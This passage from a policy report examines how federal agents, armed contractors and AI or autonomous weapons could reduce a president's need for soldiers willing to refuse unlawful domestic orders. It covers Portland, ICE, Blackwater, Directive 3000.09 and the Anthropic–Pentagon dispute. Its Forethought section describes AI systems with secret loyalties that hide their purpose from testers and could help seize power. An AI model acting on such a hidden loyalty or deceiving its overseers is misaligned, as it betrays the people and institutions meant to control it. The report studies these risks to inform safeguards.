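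| Duty to obey | Lawful orders, on pain of court-martial | Lawful orders, on pain of dismissal | The employer's instructions, on pain of dismissal |
| Right to quit | Not until their term ends | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal liability | Military, federal and state law | Federal and state law | Federal and state law |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply if a civilian agency hires them; unsettled if the military does |

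Federal agents can refuse an order more safely than soldiers can. They may lose their jobs, but no court can jail them for disobedience, and federal personnel law forbids their agencies to punish them for refusing an order that would require breaking the law. But they are also less likely to see a reason to refuse. Officers at the Naval War College thought restoring order was a job for the police. Federal agents are police, so the norm of non-interference gives them no reason to stay out of a protest.

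### Federal agents in Portland, 2020

In the summer of 2020, protesters gathered nightly outside the federal courthouse in Portland, Oregon, and some attacked the building. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent border, immigration and other officers under a statute that lets it assign its staff to protect federal property. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2021) concluded that the department had the authority to do this but was unprepared. OPB's *DHS sent more than 750 federal officers* (2021) reported that 755 officers took part at a cost of more than $12 million, and that few of them had trained in riot and crowd control, their main task. DHS later counted 1,315 personnel through March 2021, including some intelligence staff. Officers reported hundreds of injuries.

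In an alert that November, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found that the head of the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings, had not properly designated the officers under the statute. Without that designation, border and immigration officers typically lack the authority the statute grants. Some of the officers may not have been trained on the statute before they arrived.

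Agents in camouflage pulled people off the street into unmarked vehicles, and the mayor and governor demanded that the agents leave. Oregon sued, but a federal judge denied its request for an emergency order because the state lacked standing. The president had not taken control of any of the state's troops, as he did in the Guard cases that governors brought in 2025. The agents pulled back at the end of July after Governor Kate Brown agreed to have state police protect the area around the courthouse.

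### The growth of immigration enforcement

The forces available for such an operation are now much larger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, had 29,000 employees in July 2026, about 8,000 more than when Trump returned to office. Berzon and Aleaziz (2026) reported in the New York Times' *ICE Plans 5,000 New Hires to Help With Deportation Drive* that ICE wanted to hire another 5,000 by the end of the year.

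In January 2026, DHS announced that ICE had hired 12,000 officers and agents in under a year, more than doubling their number to 22,000, according to Police1's *DHS: ICE recruitment campaigns doubled agency size*. Federal personnel records suggest a slower pace. Uno TV's *ICE registra elevada cifra de dimisiones y despidos* (2026) reported about 12,000 hires between January 2025 and June 2026, including 4,400 in the last six months of that period, which leaves about 7,600 for 2025. DHS may have counted recruits who had accepted a job but had not started.

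ICE hired so fast partly by taking shortcuts. It cut its course for recruits to 42 days and returned to the usual 72 in May 2026, according to *Trump administration to hire 5,000 more Immigration and Enforcement agents* (Figueroa Hernandez, 2026). By the spring it had removed hundreds of new hires, and in September nearly 7,500 people were still waiting for full background checks. In December the DHS inspector general concluded that the shortcuts had "weakened officer readiness", according to *Trump’s Push to Hire 12,000 ICE Officers ‘Weakened Readiness’* (Hanson, 2026).

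In January 2026, immigration officers shot dead two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during operations in Minneapolis. Trump never invoked the Insurrection Act there, and he needed no proclamation to deploy the officers. ICE's acting director later told Congress that the agency had opened 37 investigations into officers' use of force in 2025, but he did not say whether it had fired anyone, according to KIOS's *Acting ICE director says he's resigning amid record-breaking shutdown* (2026).

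Democrats in Congress refused to fund DHS without changes to immigration enforcement. After nearly six months, Republicans passed the funding on their own, by 214 to 212 in the House. Associated Press' *Trump signs bill giving nearly $70B to his immigration enforcement agenda* (2026) put ICE's share at $38 billion and the Border Patrol's at $26 billion, enough to fund both for three years. This advance funding weakens one of Congress's main checks on the agencies. The Democrats who won both houses in November cannot stop them by withholding the next budget, and the president could veto a bill to take the money back.

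ICE officers are free to leave, and many do. More than 2,900 employees left in the first half of 2026, about a tenth of the workforce, and over half of them resigned. In IBTimes UK's *ICE Officers Reveal Operational Chaos Inside Agency Amid Trump Mass Deportation Push*, officers complained mostly about quotas, cancelled leave and disorganisation, and less about the law. The departures did not slow the agency down, because it hired people faster than it lost them. It arrested 50,925 people in August, more than in July, already a very busy month. Officers can quit rather than act against their conscience, but their resignations restrain the agency only if it has trouble replacing them.

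### Private guards in New Orleans, 2005

President Bush hesitated for days before sending active-duty troops to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and he gave them no police powers. But private guards with rifles were soon on the streets. The best-known guards worked for Blackwater, a security firm founded by Erik Prince, a former Navy SEAL.

A DHS spokesman said he knew of no federal plans to hire such firms. Days later the government announced a contract for 164 armed Blackwater guards to protect Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reconstruction projects, according to The Nation's *Blackwater Down*. One guard wore a gold badge and told Democracy Now! reporters that Louisiana's governor had deputised him. If he was right, he had state powers as well as a federal contract, and a resident he stopped could not easily have told which government was responsible for him.

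The government paid Blackwater $950 a day for each guard, while several guards said they received $350 (The Nation's *In the Black(water)*). The firm's FEMA work eventually brought it a $73 million contract. Much of the work was harmless. A FEMA worker told KUNR (2007) that the guards walked staff to their cars and made her feel secure. The deployment is important here because hiring armed men to work in an American city took only a contract with a civilian agency.

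### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards protecting State Department staff in Baghdad opened fire on traffic in Nisour Square. Iraqi investigators counted 17 dead civilians. The guards claimed they had come under attack, but the FBI found that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified.

The prosecution took most of a decade. In 2009 a judge dismissed the charges because prosecutors had misused statements the guards had been compelled to give to State Department investigators. An appeals court revived the case in April 2011, as Common Dreams' *Haunted by the Nightmare of Katrina* (2011) noted. In 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three others of manslaughter. An appeals court then ordered a new trial for Slatten, which ended in a hung jury. A third jury convicted him of murder in December 2018, and he received a life sentence. The other three eventually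 received between 12 and 15 years. Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

The case shows that civilian courts can convict contractors of serious crimes and that a president can undo the result. A guard who expects a pardon has less to fear from federal prosecutors, but he could still face a state murder charge for a killing inside the United States. A federal agent or soldier might escape a state trial by persuading a federal judge that he was doing his duty under federal law and used no more force than he reasonably thought necessary. A contractor might try the same argument.

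### The law on contractors who work with the military

The guards' lawyers also argued that no American court could try them. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 lets federal prosecutors charge civilians who accompany the armed forces abroad. In 2004 Congress extended it to contractors of other agencies if their work supports a Defense Department mission. The guards worked for the State Department, but the courts held that the act covered them because protecting diplomats in Iraq supported the Defense Department's mission there. The act does not apply to crimes inside the United States, where ordinary criminal law covers contractors.

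In theory, military law could apply to contractors working inside the United States. Since 2006 the Uniform Code of Military Justice has covered civilians "serving with or accompanying an armed force in the field" during a contingency operation, which by definition includes call-ups under the Insurrection Act. But "in the field" usually implies operations against an enemy, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly stopped military courts from trying American civilians. In 2012 the highest military appeals court upheld the conviction of a contractor in Iraq partly because he was not an American citizen. A private guard working beside soldiers in Chicago would therefore almost certainly be under the jurisdiction of civilian courts. A captain could not have him court-martialled for disobedience, and he would have no training in when a soldier must refuse an order.

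An older law limits private armies more directly. In 1892, agents from the Pinkerton detective agency fought a gun battle with striking steelworkers at Homestead, Pennsylvania. Congress responded the next year by forbidding the government to employ anyone from Pinkerton "or similar organization". A federal appeals court decided in 1977 that this covers only firms that offer quasi-military forces for hire. Agencies may therefore hire companies to guard buildings, but the law would probably bar them from hiring a company that offered a battalion to clear a public square.

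### Proposals for a private deportation force

Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Prince and other military contractors sent his advisers a 26-page plan to deport 12 million people before the 2026 midterm elections. Salon's *The Blackwater plan for Trump's mass deportations* (2025), which relied on a copy obtained by Politico, described a $25 billion plan with "processing camps", 100 planes and a "small army" of private citizens with arrest powers. The plan would have deputised 10,000 people, including former law enforcement officers, according to the Latin Times.

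Salon reported that discussions with White House officials were under way, but the planners denied it. Bill Mathews, Blackwater's former chief operating officer, said there had been "zero show of interest" from the government, and Erik Prince also saw no sign of interest, according to The Hill's *Former Blackwater CEO*. Prince later proposed flying migrants to a prison in El Salvador, part of which a treaty would make American territory. The Independent Media Institute's *What Are Erik Prince's Plans for the Second Trump Administration* (2025) reported that Trump and El Salvador's president were interested in the proposal, but the two governments do not appear to have signed such a treaty.

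ICE has since hired companies for much of the work around an arrest. In December 2025 it gave 13 firms contracts worth up to $1.2 billion to find out where immigrants live and work, with possible bonuses for results. Scripps News' *Small companies score big contracts to search for undocumented immigrants* found that one of them, Fraud Inc., operated from an apartment in Texas. The contracts allow these firms to watch and photograph a home, but not to arrest the person inside.

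Other contractors carry guns. On 31 August 2026 ICE hired GardaWorld, a Canadian-owned security firm, to provide round-the-clock armed transport for detainees in all 254 Texas counties, under a contract worth up to $382 million (La Opinión's *GardaWorld obtiene $382 millones de ICE para trasladar inmigrantes detenidos en Texas* (2026)). ICE suspended the contract after a rival company challenged the award, according to Global News' *New ICE contracts for Quebec-based security firm involved with ‘Alligator Alcatraz’* (2026). The challenge, an ordinary business dispute, stopped the work faster than most lawsuits over troops have stopped deployments.

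### Firms that supply services instead of guards

Companies that don't supply armed personnel can also obstruct an operation. The military depends on contractors to repair aircraft, store data and maintain software, and some AI companies have set limits on how it may use their models. If the mechanics who service a helicopter fleet walk out, the fleet will soon be grounded even if its pilots are willing to fly.

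More specialised services are harder to replace. IBTimes UK's *Trump's ICE Gives Deportation Contractor $1.28B Deal* reported that ICE gave CSI Aviation, which runs its deportation flights, a further staffing contract without competition because the agency's operations relied on the company's own systems. CSI could cause serious disruption by leaving, but it has shown no wish to do so. When it was sued over flights that took Venezuelan men to a Salvadoran prison, it responded that ICE had chosen the passengers.

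A company may also leave without stopping the work. The French owner of Capgemini Government Solutions announced in February 2026 that it would sell the unit, after criticism of the unit's contract to trace immigrants. In August the unit received the largest of ICE's new tracing orders, worth $14.5 million (MundoNow's *ICE Immigrant Tracking Contracts Reach $57.1 Million* (2026)). The president can also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business. A software supplier that quits the night before a deployment will probably not stop it.

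### Whether contractors are easier to control

Contractors are a worrying substitute for soldiers because they have no tradition of staying out of politics. Paying them a bonus for each person they find also encourages them to rush. Their contracts are often secret, and using contractors lets the president avoid the public argument that comes with sending troops.

But a contractor can quit without risking prison, and victims can sue his employer. A company with other customers may care more about its reputation than a battalion does. The government can also replace a bad firm quickly. In March 2026 ICE dropped the company running its largest detention camp, in El Paso, after reports of medical neglect and of guards who used force (WTOP News' *ICE replaces contractor at largest detention camp after scrutiny of living conditions* (2026)). The power to replace firms prevents abuse only if the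 government objects to the firm's conduct. If the president wants the abuse, he will keep the contractor and replace any that refuse.

American states have less power to restrain federal contractors through licensing than Iraq had over Blackwater, which lost its State Department work there after Iraq refused it a licence in 2009. The Supreme Court held in 1956 that Arkansas could not require a contractor to obtain a state licence before working on a federal project. If Illinois revoked a federal security contractor's licence, it might have to defend the decision in federal court while the guards kept working.

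### How large a force they could supply

If DHS's figure of 22,000 ICE officers and agents is accurate and the president sent all of them to patrol cities, about 5,200 would be on duty at any moment, working eight-hour shifts five days a week. Twelve-hour shifts without days off would raise that to 11,000 until the officers wore out. More than 13,500 troops went to Los Angeles in 1992, so ICE could perhaps replace troops in one very large city, but it would have to abandon its work everywhere else. The Justice Department counted about 137,000 full-time officers across the federal government with authority to make arrests and carry guns in 2020, but many of them guard prisons or the border.

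More than a million Americans work as security guards, but most are unarmed and watch shops or offices, so a company would need time to recruit and train a force that could control a crowd. Money would be a smaller problem. At the $950 a day per guard that Blackwater charged in 2005, a force of 10,000 would cost about $3.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Congress gave ICE in June 2026. Prices have risen since 2005, but the government could afford even double that rate.

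Federal agents and contractors could seize a few buildings, or patrol a city or two, without any soldier's consent. To control many cities at once, a president would also need the military or the local police. Texas has hundreds of agreements under which sheriffs and police help ICE enforce immigration law, but New York's legislature banned such agreements in 2026.

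## How AI and autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers' consent

A president who cannot find enough willing soldiers, federal agents and armed contractors could use machines to reduce the number of people needed. Machines already do some of the work in domestic operations, and each job they take over leaves one fewer person who might object.

### Six jobs in a domestic operation

Before soldiers can clear a square occupied by protesters in a state capital, someone has to watch the protesters, plan the operation, and bring in troops and equipment. The troops then control the crowd and keep weapons ready, while mechanics and technicians keep vehicles, radios and computers working.

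| Function | What people do | What machines do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Follow and identify people, read records | Film from the air, search and summarise records |
| Planning | Write orders, choose units, consult lawyers | Analyse information for officers, who make the decisions |
| Transport | Drive and fly | Drive taxis in some cities; rarely carry troops |
| Crowd control | Hold lines, close roads, detain people | Watch crowds and drop tear gas under remote control |
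| Armed force | Carry and fire weapons | Fire under remote control; shoot down incoming missiles automatically |
| Maintenance | Repair, refuel and reload | Help predict faults |

Surveillance is the task closest to automation. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A language model is an AI system that produces text and, with the right tools, carries out tasks on a computer. The military's terms of use allow it to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Listing everyone who attended an opposition party's rallies would once have taken many analysts, any of whom could have refused or told a reporter. One official with a capable model and the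 right records might now be able to do it alone.

The military also uses AI in planning. It confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Planning gives officers a chance to raise doubts, as General Sherman and others did in Los Angeles in 2025. If software writes the plan, a commander still has to approve it, but fewer staff officers will have read it closely enough to notice a problem.

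Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and the Army has tested driverless trucks that follow a lead vehicle. Human drivers and pilots still move most troops.

Crowd control is much harder to automate. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on crowds at the Gaza border in 2018, but a drone cannot check a protester's papers or carry her away if she sits down. A president with only drones could clear a square with gas or gunfire but could not arrest anyone. Soldiers might disagree about whether an order to arrest the protesters was lawful, but an order to shoot them would be manifestly unlawful, whether soldiers or drones carried it out.

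In 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb on a remote-controlled robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. People made the decision to kill him and steered the robot. The military's defensive weapons can detect and shoot down a missile without waiting for a person to act, but they target objects, and identifying a dangerous person in a crowd is much harder.

Maintenance workers may become a stronger check on unlawful orders as fewer people perform the military's other functions. Drones need batteries, spare parts, radio links and software updates, and many of the technicians who supply them work for contractors. If these technicians refused to work, they could ground the fleet. But a technician in a distant hangar cannot see what protesters are doing and may not know what the drones are being used for.

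### How many soldiers would have to refuse

A simple calculation shows how partial automation weakens refusal. Suppose an operation needs F units, each of which is one soldier or one machine that can do a soldier's job. N soldiers are available, a share c of them comply, and the president has A autonomous units. Refusal blocks the operation only if

cN + A < F

or, in terms of compliance, only if c is less than (F − A) / N.

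Take an operation that needs 10,000 units when 40,000 soldiers are available.

| Autonomous units (A) | Compliance must fall below | Soldiers who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | More than 30,000 |
| 5,000 | 12.5% | More than 35,000 |
| 9,000 | 2.5% | More than 39,000 |
| 10,000 | Refusal cannot block it | – |

In the first row, the president could have enough troops even without machines. Between a third and a half of the troops in the Human Security Lab's 2025 poll said they would disobey orders such as an order to shoot civilians. If half of the 40,000 soldiers in this row refused, the president would still have 20,000, twice as many as he needs. When an operation is small compared with the army, he can look for willing units, as Chinese leaders did in 1989.

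Refusal is a stronger check on large operations, and machines make more difference in them. Suppose the president needs 36,000 soldiers or machines to control several cities, and has the same 40,000 soldiers available. Without machines, the operation fails if more than 10% of the soldiers refuse. With 10,000 autonomous machines, it fails only if more than 35% refuse.

The calculation omits several things, above all soldiers who actively resist. Some of those who refuse might park trucks across a bridge, lock up the ammunition or stand between the machines and the protesters. If R is the number of soldiers and machines that they keep busy, the operation fails when

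cN + A − R < F

Suppose an operation needs more than 8,000 machines, and the president sends 10,000 after every soldier refuses to take part. If the soldiers tie down 2,000 of the machines, he no longer has enough. Active resistance can therefore still block an operation when refusal alone no longer can. It is also far more dangerous than refusal, because it could turn into a battle between parts of the same army. Resisting goes well beyond the duty to refuse an unlawful order, and the rules on that duty give soldiers little guidance about when they may obstruct a unit that obeys.

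The machines also need people, so a small group with rare skills can matter more than a division of infantry. If one technician can keep ten machines running, 10,000 machines need 1,000 technicians. If only 600 agree to work, 6,000 machines will run and the president will again need 4,000 willing soldiers, a tenth of those available.

Compliance is also not a fixed number, since one refusal can encourage others. Machines might weaken that effect, because a soldier who expects drones to clear the square whether or not he goes has less reason to risk prison by staying behind. But a crowd might grow after people see machines attack it, and the operation would then need more units than the president had planned for. The equation also wrongly treats machines and soldiers as interchangeable in crowd control.

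### Forethought's three risks

The calculation depends on some soldiers still being needed. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers what happens if none are. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It acknowledges that the risks it describes all depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025.

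One risk is that AI systems in the government or the army will be openly loyal to a single leader. This risk depends on the armed forces having widely deployed machines that can fight without people. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should prevail when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. This could happen without a conspiracy, because a president is already commander-in-chief and an engineer asked to make the army's robots obey the president would find it hard to say what was wrong with the request.

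An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the army while it pursues the aims of someone else, most likely, in Forethought's view, an executive at the company that developed it. The system must be able to hide its purpose from testers, and the army must deploy it. An executive could plant such a loyalty more easily if AI systems had replaced most of the researchers who might notice. In 2025, Forethought judged that AI deception was still basic and easy to detect, and that inserting a secret loyalty would take a lot of technical work. This risk is less directly about refusal, because soldiers might not know there was an order to refuse until the machines had begun to act.

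Exclusive access means that a few people alone control the most capable AI. They could use it to design weapons, hack an army's machines or plan a political takeover. They might build a force in secret, so they would not need the state to have automated its own forces. They would need a large lead over everyone else, though, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system with human-level efficiency.

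The three risks can reinforce one another. An executive whose company relies on obedient AI could order that AI to make the next generation of AI systems secretly loyal to him, and the army could later use those systems in its drones.

Singular loyalty is the most relevant risk when a president wants to use force at home, because he could pursue it through ordinary purchases and orders. Militaries have good reason to be careful with machines that might turn on their commanders. Forethought accepts that they will be, but expects competition with rival powers or a crisis to overcome that caution. That is plausible for weapons useful in a foreign war, which a president could later try to use at home.

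Forethought also points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. This makes its scenarios more plausible, since a leader would not have to automate the whole army. But those coups succeeded where the battalions could stop other forces from intervening. A few thousand obedient machines in the capital would still face an army of more than a million people, many of whom might actively resist. A coup would be much safer for the leader if the machines could also deter or disable the rest of the army, but that would take far more machines or far better ones.

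### Machines that refuse

The most direct remedy is law-following AI, which is designed to refuse instructions that break the law, including those from the person or institution it works for. Forethought recommends that developers adopt rules requiring their systems to follow the law and refuse to assist with coups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power.

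Some software already refuses instructions. For example, a chatbot will usually not explain how to make mustard gas. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel calls this agentic refusal, meaning that a system rejects or departs from an instruction to serve a higher goal. A weapon might similarly decline to strike a target because many civilians are nearby. He notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse illegal orders, which implies that the ability to refuse would make them less objectionable.

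Holland Michel argues that preventing someone from breaking the law is different from enabling him to follow it. If a commander orders an unlawful strike and the weapon blocks it, the civilians survive, but the commander has not complied with the law, because the weapon took the choice away from him. The better the weapon gets at blocking unlawful strikes, the less its user exercises the legal judgment that lawful use is supposed to require.

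His argument is stronger on a battlefield than in the occupied square. In war, the law relies on commanders to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians, and an officer who leaves this to the machine may get worse at it. When a president knowingly orders an attack on peaceful protesters, protecting their lives matters more than preserving his chance to obey the law. But Holland Michel's worry does apply to the many officers between the president and the machine. A captain may stop asking whether an order is lawful if he assumes the drone would reject an unlawful one.

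Machine refusal also varies less than human refusal. Among 40,000 soldiers, some will refuse early, some late and some never. Ten thousand drones running the same software will probably all refuse or all obey, so the president's force calculation includes either all of them or none. If the designers get the rule right, no soldier has to be brave enough to refuse first, but any mistake in the rule will be in every drone. No president could change the consciences of 10,000 soldiers at once, but whoever controls the software can change the rule in every drone with one update.

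### Human control and Directive 3000.09

A machine that can overrule its commander is hard to reconcile with human control of weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define that phrase, as the Arms Control Association complained. CNAS (2023) noted that the wording had not changed since the previous version and was central to the American position at the United Nations.

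Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships by attacking missiles and other objects. Lawyers must also check that each weapon complies with domestic and international law.

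The directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so it would apply to drones with tear gas over the occupied square. What it would require depends on who chooses the targets:

- A drone that only films the protesters is an unarmed platform, so the directive does not apply.
- If an operator picks out each person and the drone then fires gas at him, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The general rules apply, but the special review does not.
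- If the operator tells the drone to gas anyone who crosses a line and it chooses the people itself, it is autonomous, and the three officials must approve it.

The directive does not cover AI that plans an operation or compiles lists of protesters, because such AI is not a weapon. It also does not bind other parts of the government. When the new version appeared, Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out that no government-wide policy covered autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. An immigration agency could buy the same gas drones without asking the three officials. The directive is also only department policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without Congress.

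The directive already calls for a limited kind of machine refusal. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. It must also be possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These safeguards keep the weapon within its commander's intent, but law-following AI would have to refuse the commander's orders when they were unlawful.

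It is hard to decide who, if anyone, should be able to override a machine's refusal. If a commander can do so alone, the safeguard won't stop a commander who means to break the law. If nobody can, a faulty machine might refuse to protect a courthouse from an armed mob, and the elected president could not overrule it. Requiring a second person outside the chain of command, such as a judge, to consent to any override would reduce both dangers but might be too slow for a riot.

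If an order is doubtful rather than clearly unlawful, a machine could follow the procedure Kurt Shulkitas proposed for officers with constitutional concerns, carrying out the order and sending a record of it to an inspector general. This would keep civilians in charge, and reporting would not depend on an officer's willingness to risk a promotion.

### Who decides what the law is

An AI built to follow the law needs a way to determine what the law is. Forethought asks what such an AI should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when it lacks the context to judge. The events in Los Angeles in the summer of 2025 show how much the answer matters, even short of a constitutional crisis.

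Suppose robots instead of Guard members had been sent to close the road in Long Beach. If the Defense Department had supplied their legal rules, including the "constitutional exception" for protecting federal agents, the robots would have closed the road. If the manufacturer had programmed them with a strict reading of the Posse Comitatus Act, the robots would have refused. They would probably also have refused at Camarillo, where a crowd was throwing rocks at federal vehicles. A private company would then have settled a question that judges were still arguing about. If the robots had followed whichever court order was in force, they would have complied all summer, because the appeals judges had let the deployment go ahead.

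Machines would therefore do little better than soldiers with orders whose legality is disputed, but they might do much better with manifestly unlawful ones. A drone does not fear a court-martial or hate the people in front of it, and it would not need to see another drone refuse first. Soldiers, courts and both political parties also accept rules against attacking people who threaten nobody, so building such a rule into the machines would take little power from elected leaders.

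Even that rule works only if the machine has accurate information. A commander could falsely tell it that the marchers are armed, and Forethought expects leaders to use AI to help them write justifications that other AI systems will accept. A machine that relied on its own cameras would be harder to deceive in this way, but it might mistake a lit cigarette for a gunshot, as a Guard machine gunner did in Detroit.

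### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The military and an AI supplier have already disagreed over whether the supplier may limit what the military does with its AI. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

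Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier as a possible source of spying or sabotage. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

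The department argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a vendor, should decide how the military uses technology it has bought. It also feared that a model might refuse to work during an operation and that people could die as a result. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, similarly wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product creates uncertainty in operations.

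Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He also said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The government later gave the appeals court evidence that Anthropic had said one potential operation would violate its terms, according to an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

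Anthropic's two bans address different problems. Mass surveillance of Americans might be lawful and still damage constitutional government, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent it. This is the best argument for the company's position, but it also gave the department grounds to object, because the company was claiming a say over lawful decisions that belong to people whom voters can remove. Still, the phrase "all lawful uses" offers less protection than it seems to if the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful.

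Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond. She found no sign that officials truly feared sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential to national security just days before he called Anthropic a risk, and the department kept negotiating a contract afterwards. She agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

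On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The statute in that case covers risks from "any person", whereas the one in the California case refers to an "adversary", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the answer depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malicious intent.

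On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

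The appeals ruling could affect law-following AI. Anthropic's bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were only terms in a contract, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop it. But the appeals judges were also concerned about what Anthropic trains the model to refuse. They found it reasonable to fear that the company would design Claude to reject tasks that the department considers authorised. A company that sold the army a law-following drone could face the same objection if the drone refused something that government lawyers had approved. The ruling does not prevent Congress from requiring such refusals by statute.

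OpenAI says its contracts with the department prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department has accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like those it rejected from another company, although the exact terms may differ.

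The department still had AI after Anthropic's refusal. The government required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while it looked for replacements (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). As of 11 September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun to deploy models adapted for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing Anthropic took about seven months, and the military could use Claude for most of that time.

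## How much weight forecasts of AI-enabled power seizure should give to military refusal

If machines reduce a president's need for soldiers, the soldiers' willingness to refuse unlawful orders protects the country less. How much less depends on who tries to seize power, how they do it and how soon.

### Published forecasts

Few people have published a probability for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on the subject, gave 10% in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) and called the figure "very made up". He explained it with two uncertain steps, each about 40% likely. First, someone who controls powerful AI would have to decide to do something egregious before anyone has put checks in place. Then the technical plan would have to work. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 16%, which he treated as roughly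 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a company executive and a president could each attempt a coup.

Three weeks earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson had also put the chance of a coup in the next 30 years at 10%, and at about 2% from existing political trends if AI played no part. He gave no number for the next five years but would not rule out a coup in that time.

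Davidson thinks American troops are so opposed to breaking the law that a president would get little help from them in a coup today. He worries about machines that can fully replace soldiers, because a leader whose soldiers merely use AI still depends on them. The gap between his 2% and 10% figures therefore partly reflects the loss of military refusal as a safeguard. But neither of his two steps is about soldiers, and he does not separate this loss from AI's other effects, such as better political strategy.

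Forethought calls human reluctance to follow illegal orders "a crucial check on power" but gives no probability for a coup or for refusal. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* gives no overall probability either. She notes that mature democracies almost never have coups and, like Forethought, treats AI as a way to seize power without needing human support.

Other forecasts cover American democracy in general. For Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 political scientists estimated what kind of political system the country would have in 2032. On average, they gave an 8% chance to a system in which voters cannot remove their leaders and those leaders face no real checks, and a 27% chance to one with unfair elections and weak checks. The question did not mention AI or the military. Bright Line Watch adjusts these experts' forecasts of specific events because their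 past forecasts were too pessimistic.

In June 2026, related questions on the forecasting website Metaculus' page *Will an active duty U.S. senior military leader join an election campaign* showed a 40% chance that a president would invoke the Insurrection Act in 2027 or 2028, and a 51% chance that the executive branch would order officials not to enforce court orders in those years. Such forecasts help estimate the chances of the early stages of a power seizure, but nobody appears to have published a forecast of whether soldiers would refuse to take part.

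### Three routes to power

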